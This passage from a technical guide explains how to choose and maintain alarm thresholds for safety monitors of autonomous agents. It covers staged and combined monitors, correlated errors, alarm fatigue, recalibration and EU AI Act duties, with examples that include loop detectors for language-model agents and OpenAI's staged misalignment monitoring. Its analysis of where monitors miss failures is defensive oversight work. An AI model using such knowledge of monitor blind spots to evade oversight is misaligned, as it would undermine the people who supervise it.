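The robot should slow down once the risk passes 2% and stop once it passes 22.5%. If stopping were the only option, the best threshold would be 11%. Adding the option to slow down therefore makes the robot react earlier and stop less often.

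The higher threshold comes from the earlier cost formula, applied to the difference between the two responses:

(C stop − C slow) / ((r stop − r slow) × L)

Here C is the cost of a response, r the share of the harm it averts and L the harm of a violation.

An operator can also compare staged rules by counting errors. Take the imaginary monitor with thresholds of 15%, 30% and 60%, which watched 1,000 episodes with 50 violations, and apply the robot's costs. Ignoring alarms that come too late, the totals are:

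| Rule | False stops | Cost of responses | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at 15% | 238 | 284 | 86 | 370 |
| Stop at 30% | 95 | 135 | 140 | 275 |
| Stop at 60% | 19 | 47 | 248 | 295 |
| Slow down at 15%, stop at 60% | 19 | 75 | 158 | 233 |

The staged rule costs 15% less than the best single threshold and causes a fifth as many false stops. It allows slightly more harm than stopping at 30%, so an operator with a strict limit on harm might still prefer the single threshold.

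Slowing down also gives the monitor more time to observe, a benefit these totals leave out. At 25 meters per second, the car in the braking example has to start full braking 52 meters before a stationary obstacle. From 100 meters away, it reaches that point in 1.9 seconds. If it first slows to 20 meters per second at a gentle 2 m/s², it then needs only 33 meters to stop, and full braking can wait until 3.0 seconds have passed. The monitor gains 1.1 seconds in which the danger may become clear or disappear.

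The milder response has to carry a small loss relative to the harm it averts. If slowing the robot down carried a loss of 0.6 instead of 0.1, stopping would be the better choice at every risk high enough to justify a response. Some responses are also less mild than they look. In tests by Vasudev and colleagues, undoing a language-model agent's last action sharply lowered one agent's success rate.

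Slowing down also changes the rest of the episode. The robot may meet situations it rarely met at full speed, so the monitor's later scores may differ from those in the original test. To set the stop threshold, the operator needs test episodes in which the robot slows down at the first threshold but the stop is disconnected.

### One monitor at two settings

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) suggest different uses for strict and lenient settings of the same monitor. They studied recorded runs of language-model agents, including SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs. Their method labels each step, for example as "search" or "edit", and maps which kinds of step follow which. The monitor replays a run on this map and raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of how much the agent loops through the same states, passes a threshold.

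The results for SWE-agent fit a test set of 400 runs, of which 337 failed and 63 succeeded. The counts of false alarms below follow from the reported precision and the share of failures caught:

| Threshold on cycle rate | Failures caught | Precision | Successful runs with an alarm | Average alarm time (share of run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85.2% | 86.4% | 45 of 63 | 39% |
| 0.842 | 65.3% | 90.5% | 23 of 63 | 47% |
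| 0.917 | 38.9% | 95.6% | 6 of 63 | 63% |
| 0.957 | 11.3% | 100% | 0 of 63 | 59% |

Cho and colleagues suggest the strictest setting for automatic interventions such as resetting the agent, where a false alarm has serious consequences, and the most lenient setting for alerting a person.

Matching each setting to a response is sound, but the lenient setting is much weaker than its precision suggests. Because 84.3% of the runs failed, a monitor that flagged every run would have a precision only two points below the lenient setting's. The lenient setting raised alarms in 85% of the failed runs and 71% of the successful ones, so an alarm gives the person little information. If only 10% of runs failed, its precision would be about 12%. The 0.917 setting separates failures from successes far better and might be a more useful alert, although it catches only 39% of failures.

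The strictest setting raised no false alarms in just 63 successful runs, so its actual false positive rate could still be as high as nearly 5%. Its average alarm time is earlier than that of the next strictest setting only because the two averages cover different failures, as with SMARLA's rules on the highway.

The way these agents fail also limits what the strict setting can catch. Cho and colleagues found that in 44% of failed runs the agent was stuck in an editing loop, with an average cycle rate of 0.924. In the other 56% it gave up early and usually submitted a wrong solution, with an average cycle rate of 0.755. A monitor that waits for heavy looping will miss most of that second group.

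A staged response also needs some time between the first threshold and the second. By a separate measure, Cho and colleagues classified 97% of SWE-agent's failures as sudden, with no gradual decline beforehand. If a monitor's score crosses both thresholds in one step, the mild response has no time to help.

Results on other tasks were mixed. With a second rule, based on how many different states a run had visited, the monitor was right in 76% of its alarms on airline customer service, where about 60% of runs failed. On retail customer service, its alarms were right slightly less often than random ones would have been, and on another set of programming tasks they were no better than random. On web-browsing tasks, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones, so a loop threshold taken from one kind of task could flag successful runs more often than failed ones on another.

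### Combining several monitors

A monitor that looks for loops can't detect an agent that quits early, but a second monitor with different evidence might. The operator can let any monitor trigger the response or require several to agree. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of violations and raises a false alarm in 2% of safe episodes, and suppose for now that their errors are independent:

| Rule | Violations missed | False positive rate |
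|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% |
| Either of two | 0.1² = 1% | 1 − 0.98² = about 4% |
| Both of two | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.02² = 0.04% |
| Two of three | 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% | 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12% |

Combining two monitors lowers one error rate and raises the other, much as moving a threshold does. Requiring at least two of three monitors to flag a problem before raising an alarm lowers both rates, because three monitors provide more evidence than one.

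In 10,000 episodes with 100 violations, the two-of-three rule would cause about 12 false alarms and miss 2.8 violations on average. Accepting an alarm from either of two monitors would cause 392 false alarms and miss one violation. The move from two-of-three to either-of-two adds about 210 false alarms for each further violation caught, so the two-of-three rule is the better choice unless a violation is worse than about 210 false stops. (This ignores the cost of the third monitor.)

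Waiting for monitors to agree also shortens the warning. If three monitors raise their alarms six, four and one second before a collision, a rule that accepts any alarm gives six seconds of warning, a two-of-three rule gives four, and a unanimous rule gives one. The automatic braking in the earlier example needs 3.9 seconds, so the unanimous rule would be too late even though every monitor detected the danger. The operator therefore has to count misses for the combined alarm, including alarms that come too late to act on.

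Monitors can also work in sequence. A fast first monitor checks every episode and passes the ones it flags to a slower, more accurate reviewer. Suppose the first monitor misses 2% of violations and flags 20% of safe episodes, and the reviewer misses 8% of the violations it receives and clears 95% of the false alarms. Together they miss 9.8% of violations and have a false positive rate of 1%. If 5% of episodes end in a violation, the reviewer examines only about a quarter of all episodes.

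A reviewer can't catch a violation that the first monitor missed, so the first monitor's threshold has to be low. Staged review also works only if the agent can wait for the reviewer or the danger develops slowly enough for the reviewer to act. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), as summarized in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), reports that the company monitors its own models in stages, with a first screen that accepts false alarms and later reviews that remove them. The company says its most advanced training runs skip the screen and start at the reviews.

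### Why monitors make the same mistakes

Monitors of the same agent usually make some of the same errors. If a truck hides a car from the only camera, every monitor that uses the camera misses the car. If the agent's Q-values stay high in a dangerous situation, every monitor that reads them will underestimate the risk. If three models are trained on the same 222 highway collisions, none of them learns from the kinds of collision missing from that set. Any monitor will also rate some safe episodes, such as near misses, as dangerous.

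To see how much this matters, suppose half of each monitor's errors are shared. In 5% of violations, all the monitors fail together, and in 1% of safe episodes they all raise a false alarm. The remaining errors are independent, and each monitor's own error rates are still 10% and 2%:

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, half shared | False positives, independent errors | False positives, half shared |
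|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1% | 5.3% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Both of two | 19% | 14.7% | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 0.12% | 1.0% |

The two-of-three rule still reduces both errors, but only by about half. Adding more monitors of the same kind would never bring the miss rate below 5%. An operator who multiplied the separate miss rates would expect the either-of-two rule to miss one violation in 100, but it misses about one in 19.

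For two monitors with the same miss rate m, the share of violations that both miss is

m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss together. In the example ρ is about 0.47. An operator can estimate it by running both monitors on the same episodes and counting joint misses, but these are rare. In a test with 59 violations, two independent monitors that each miss 10% would be expected to have 0.6 joint misses. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is below 1% would take 299 violations with no joint miss at all.

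The operator can reduce the overlap in the monitors' mistakes by giving them different evidence, such as radar for one and the agent's Q-values for another, and by training them on different episodes. A second monitor that is less accurate but makes different mistakes can be more useful than a near copy of the first.

### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

A single warning to a person is usually a minor, reversible step, but each alarm takes time that the person may need for another one. The attention budget in the grid competition represented this limit. Suppose one person answers alarms from the imaginary monitor during an eight-hour shift with 1,000 episodes. At three minutes per alarm, they can answer 160. With a threshold of 30%, there are 135 timely or false alarms. If these are spread evenly over the shift, the person can answer all of them and prevent 40 violations.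 With a threshold of 15%, there are 284 alarms, of which the person can answer 56%. If they can't tell which ones are real, they prevent only about 26 of the 46 violations that the monitor caught in time, so lowering the threshold makes the system less safe.

People may also respond less to each alarm when many are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes this to the common practice of setting alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most alarms are then false, so operators lose trust and respond more slowly or less often, which researchers call the cry-wolf phenomenon. Early warnings are especially prone to it because more of them are false. According to *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, drivers who have received a false alert are less likely to comply with the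 next one.

A modest drop in response can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Lowering the threshold from 30% to 15% raises the number of timely alarms from 40 to 46, but that gain disappears if people then respond in time to a 13% smaller share of the real alarms, even if they have enough time to handle every alarm.

Psychologists distinguish two ways people depend on a monitor. Compliance is responding when an alarm sounds. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance as the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. False alarms would presumably reduce mainly compliance, and misses mainly reliance, but researchers disagree about which error harms performance more.

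*Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites mixed evidence on how false alarms affect drivers. Some simulator studies found that collision warnings prone to false alarms made drivers less likely to comply, and one found that they may also slow the response to critical events. Others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates. In one study, false alarms had an advantage over perfect alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

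The paper's own experiments tested how well people detect hazards in moving road scenes with the help of sounds. In the first experiment, the warning system's only errors were missed hazards. In the second, it also raised false alarms, and participants ignored its warnings whether its reliability was high or low. This is consistent with false alarms reducing compliance but contradicts the earlier studies, in which people's performance rose and fell with the system's reliability.

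To compare the effects of false alarms and misses fairly, an experiment has to keep the monitor's overall accuracy constant. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes such a design, in which people searched for mines with an automated aid. Each participant used the aid at two settings, with 100 trials at each, half of them with a mine. At one setting the aid raised 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, and at the other it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5. It made 17 errors at each setting, and its ability to tell mines from other objects was also the same, so the settings work like two thresholds on one monitor.

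Even this design differs from safety monitoring, where real dangers are rare, because half of its trials contained a mine. With mines that common, 87% of the alarms were correct at the first setting and 79% at the second. If only 5% of trials had contained a mine, the same error rates would have made about a quarter of the alarms correct at the first setting and a sixth at the second. People may keep responding to alarms that are mostly correct, yet ignore a monitor of rare events with the same false positive rate, because most of its alarms would be false. An operator should therefore measure how people respond in drills where real dangers are about as rare as in operation, or at least where a similar share of alarms is false.

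People stop checking very reliable automation. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that this complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment it cites, people noticed more of the automation's failures when it was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. If an operator raises the alert threshold until almost every alarm is real, the person checking the agent may fail to catch what the monitor misses, as the driver in Tempe did.

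Showing people the reasons for an automated judgment may help with the first problem. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared two levels of explanation. With less explanation, participants accepted correct advice considerably less often when the automation was less reliable. With more explanation, the difference was not statistically significant. Averaged across both levels of reliability, participants accepted 94% of correct advice with more explanation and 88% with less. The experiment tested advice rather than alarms, but it suggests that an alert should show the evidence behind it, such as the slower car ahead and the closing speed. More explanation did not prevent complacency, however. Participants who received it were still worse at rejecting wrong advice when the automation was usually right.

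## How to keep the criterion valid in operation, and who should set it

Acting on an alarm usually makes it impossible to tell whether the alarm was right. If a car brakes in response to an alarm and no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. True and false alarms then look the same in the record, so the operator can no longer count either.

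### What an intervention hides

With a threshold of 30%, the imaginary monitor from the earlier examples gave 40 timely alarms and 95 false ones in 1,000 test episodes, and it missed 10 violations. If a safety mechanism had successfully stopped the agent at every alarm, the operator would have seen 135 stopped episodes and 10 violations. A useless monitor that stopped 135 episodes at random could leave the same record if the agent were so safe that only 1.2% of its episodes would end in a violation. About 10 violations would then occur in the other 865 episodes. The first monitor would have prevented 40 violations and the second fewer than two.

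Retraining the monitor on such records can make it worse. If an engineer labels every stopped run as safe because no violation followed, 40 of the 50 dangerous episodes get the wrong label, and the new monitor is trained not to flag the patterns that the old one detected. Leaving out the stopped runs avoids the wrong labels, but then the only violations in the training data are the 10 that the monitor missed.

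Hospitals have a similar problem with software that alerts staff to patients at risk. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) points out that bad outcomes after a first alert are only potentially preventable, so counting them gives an upper bound on the benefit. Likewise, the 40 timely alarms give an upper bound on the number of violations prevented. If the safety mechanism works only half the time, they prevent 20 violations.

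### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Before launch, the operator can run the monitor with its alarms disconnected, as in the earlier tests. On a real machine, this is acceptable only if violations do little harm or a person stands ready to intervene, and interventions also hide whether a violation would have occurred. The results apply only to the agent and conditions in the trial.

After launch, the operator can continue stopped runs in a simulator. The system saves the state at each alarm, and the simulator runs from that state many times with the agent still in control. If six of 20 continuations end in a violation, the estimated risk at that alarm is 30%. The average over all alarms estimates the monitor's precision, and the times of the simulated violations show how much warning it gave.

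The *RESCUE* experiments on robot arms also continued runs from saved states, but they did so in a simulator, which could save everything. A recording from a real road doesn't include the other driver's intentions. If simulated drivers leave the lane more readily than real ones, the replays will make true alarms look false, and more replays won't correct this. To check for this bias, the operator can replay runs from the silent trial and compare the simulated outcomes with the real ones.

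Experts can also watch a recording up to the alarm and judge what would have happened next. They may notice things the simulator leaves out, but knowing that the monitor raised an alarm can influence them. Recordings from the silent trial, cut off at a similar point, can show how often they are wrong. Suppose they judge dangerous and safe runs correctly 80% of the time, and they consider 38% of alarms justified. The true share is then

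(0.38 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 30%

where 0.20 is the share of safe runs that they mistake for dangerous ones. Experts who were right only half the time would provide no information.

The most direct evidence comes from ignoring a random sample of alarms. The sample must be random because staff would otherwise ignore the alarms that look false. Estimating a precision of about 30% to within ten percentage points takes around 80 ignored alarms, about 24 of which would end in a violation. For the warehouse cart, a knocked-over crate is as bad as five needless stops and stopping averts 90% of the harm, so the experiment would do as much net harm as about 28 needless stops. With the robot arm, the operator would be letting a machine hit people to collect data. Ignoring alarms at random is therefore acceptable only where a violation does little or no harm.

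Runs that came close to the threshold without crossing it are no substitute, because they look safer than the full group of runs that came close. Many of the runs that became more dangerous crossed the threshold, and the safety mechanism stopped them.

### Signs that the criterion has gone stale

Some changes show up in the operator's records even when the outcomes are hidden:

| Sign | Possible causes | First check |
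|---|---|---|
| More alarms | New conditions, a faulty sensor, a more dangerous agent | Test the sensors and replay recent alarms |
| Fewer alarms | A safer agent, or a monitor that no longer recognizes danger | Look for near misses without an alarm |
| Violations without alarms | A danger that was missing from the training data | See whether the score rose at all |
| Less time left at the alarm | Higher speeds, slower computation, more sudden dangers | Count the alarms that left too little time |
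| People override or mute alarms | Too many false alarms, or pressure to finish the work | Examine what happened after the overrides |

These numbers also vary by chance. The imaginary monitor raised 139 alarms in its 1,000 test episodes, including four that came too late. Another 1,000 episodes could easily produce 30 more or fewer even if nothing had changed, so only a count below about 109 or above about 169 is a clear sign of change. A steady count doesn't rule out a change, because the total would stay the same if timely alarms fell from 40 to 20 while false ones rose from 95 to 115.

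The rate of missed violations is harder to judge because they are rarer. An operator who expects one a year will see three or more in about 8% of years by chance, and four or more in about 2%. If a violation can kill someone, each missed one deserves an investigation even when the total could be due to chance.

When an intervention prevents a failure, the operator can't observe the lead time but can still measure how much time was left at the alarm, for example by dividing the gap to the car ahead by the closing speed. Automatic braking in the earlier example needs 3.9 seconds. If the typical time left falls from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds, the spare time has shrunk from 1.3 to 0.3 seconds, even though there may not have been a collision yet.

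Muting an alarm has the same effect as raising its threshold to infinity. People may mute an alarm because of alarm fatigue, so the operator should record who muted it, why and for how long. Overrides reveal outcomes, but only for the alarms that people chose to ignore.

SMARLA, the highway monitor, ignores any group of states that was missing from its training data. Zolfagharian and colleagues list such groups as a threat to its accuracy in operation, and leave retraining the monitor to include them for future work. In the meantime, an operator can use a count of these groups as one more sign, since a rising count means that the monitor is ignoring more of what the agent does.

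### Why a retrained agent needs a new calibration

A monitor that reads Q-values can fail even when the agent's behavior hasn't changed. If an engineer doubles every reward, the best policy stays the same but its Q-values double. With SMARLA's bucket width of 0.2, a state with Q-values of 0.53 and 0.71 then moves from group (3, 4) to group (6, 8). That group may be missing from the monitor's training data, or may represent a different situation there, so the old threshold is no longer reliable.

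The best bucket width depends on the reward as well as on the agent and the environment. In Cart-Pole, where the agent earns one point per step, Zolfagharian and colleagues got the most accurate predictions with widths between 0.1 and 0.3. In Mountain-Car, where it loses one point per step and 200 for a violation, the best range was 0.5 to 1,000. They found these ranges by training the monitor with many widths on 70% of the episodes and testing it on the other 30%. They call the choice of width a one-time process and did not test a retrained agent. Since a new reward changes the Q-values, an operator should expect to choose the width again after changing the reward.

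Retraining with the same reward can also change the Q-values and which situations lead to a violation. A monitor that uses camera images instead of Q-values avoids only the first problem. If retraining removes the collisions that were easiest to predict, the monitor will catch a smaller share of those that remain. The operator should therefore treat the agent, the monitor and the threshold as one version, and test them together before release.

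Conditions can also drift while the agent stays the same. For long deployments, Ward and colleagues recommend adapting the calibration or refitting the threshold. Either is risky because the operator doesn't know how stopped runs would have ended. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of normal runs raise an alarm, and later refits it with the same target but uses only runs that finished without an alarm. These runs exclude the highest scores, so the new threshold is lower and almost 10% of normal runs exceed it. After another round, 14% do. If the operator instead counts every stopped run as normal, the threshold rises as the agent becomes more dangerous.

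### Who should choose the threshold

An operator sees the delay from every stop but not the violations that stops prevent, so even a careful operator may come to regard the monitor as a nuisance. This bias is stronger because the operator usually bears the burden of false alarms, while a violation may hurt other people, such as pedestrians, patients or electricity customers. For example, much of the risk from Uber's one-second braking delay fell on people outside the car.

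The earlier example with three alarm rules shows how large the conflict can be. In 10,000 episodes, 100 of which would end in a violation without a monitor, suppose that each violation does as much harm as 100 false stops but the operator bears only a tenth of it:

| Cost, in false stops | Early rule | Middle rule |
|---|---|---|
| To the operator | 545 | 249 |
| To everyone, including the operator | 995 | 1,599 |

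The operator saves 296 by choosing the middle rule, but the ten additional violations this allows cost other people 900. Conversely, a supplier has a reason to set the threshold too low if its customers would blame it for a missed violation but it pays nothing for needless stops.

A regulator can consider harm to outsiders, and a common limit stops companies from gaining an advantage by accepting more violations. An insurer pays for violations, so it has reason to charge more for a riskier threshold. But it considers only the harm its policies cover, and when violations are rare it may need years of claims to tell a good threshold from a bad one. An independent assessor can check the operator's measurements, but this check is weak if the operator can switch to a more lenient assessor.

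The case for letting operators set the criterion is that they know how fast the safety mechanism works, what a needless stop does and when the agent has changed. If a regulator prescribed a score of 30%, that score would mean different levels of risk on different monitors, and it could be out of date after the next retraining. Regulators may also be biased towards early alarms, because the public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for needless stops. A rule that demands very early alarms could do more harm than good for a drug pump, where a needless stop can injure the patient.

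It is therefore better for outsiders to limit the harm and for the operator to choose the threshold. A regulator might set a maximum rate of violations and, where stopping is dangerous, a maximum rate of false stops. The operator would then have to show an assessor that its alarm rule stays within both limits. Making operators pay for all the harm they cause would also correct the incentive, but a small company could go bankrupt before paying for a fatal accident.

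### What a written justification should contain

Whoever chooses the threshold should write down the reasons, so that others can check them and notice when they no longer apply. For the imaginary monitor, assuming that a timely alarm always prevents the violation, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Costs assumed | One violation is as bad as 10 false stops, with a plausible range of 7 to 20. Bystanders bear most of the harm. |
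| Warning time needed | 3.9 seconds, timed in drills |
| Measured curve | At 15%, 46 of 50 violations caught in time and 238 false alarms in 950 safe episodes. At 30%, 40 and 95. At 60%, 28 and 19. |
| Chosen point | 30%, which catches 80% of violations in time (95% interval 67% to 89%) |
| Person responsible | A named safety manager with the authority to halt the deployment |
| Triggers for review | Fewer than 109 or more than 169 alarms in 1,000 episodes, any serious violation, more alarms with under 3.9 seconds left, any muted alarm, a new agent, reward, sensor or site, and in any case every six months |

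The range of estimates for how bad a violation is relative to a false stop matters more than the single figure. A threshold of 30% is the best of the three if a violation is as bad as about 6 to 24 false stops, which covers the whole plausible range. An assessor who thinks a violation is 50 times as bad as a false stop can see at once that the threshold should be 15%. The record should also identify the versions of the agent and monitor, and the operator should keep old records so that an investigator can tell which rule applied on a given day.

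### Monitoring and incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties after sale fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An operator that builds an agent for its own use can therefore be the provider. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analyzing performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The plan is part of the technical documentation, so it is a natural place to record the triggers for review. The 2026 amendment dropped a planned binding template and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

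Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, or 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm from a false alarm can count, as can harm from a miss. For example, a monitor might needlessly disconnect a grid controller and cause a lasting blackout. But an alarm that prevents harm is not an incident, so these reports can't show how many alarms were correct.

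After an incident, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes, the provider must inform the authorities before starting it. Testing new thresholds on the system itself might alter it in this way, so the provider should first save the version and threshold that were in use.

Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists both duties as in force since 2 August 2026. They will probably have little effect at first, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk start to apply only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. High-risk systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Whether retraining an agent counts as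 such a change may depend on how much it alters the agent.

The amendment moved machinery, which would include a factory robot arm, out of the direct scope of Articles 72 and 73. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices such as the drug pump, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, while medical device law still covers injuries.
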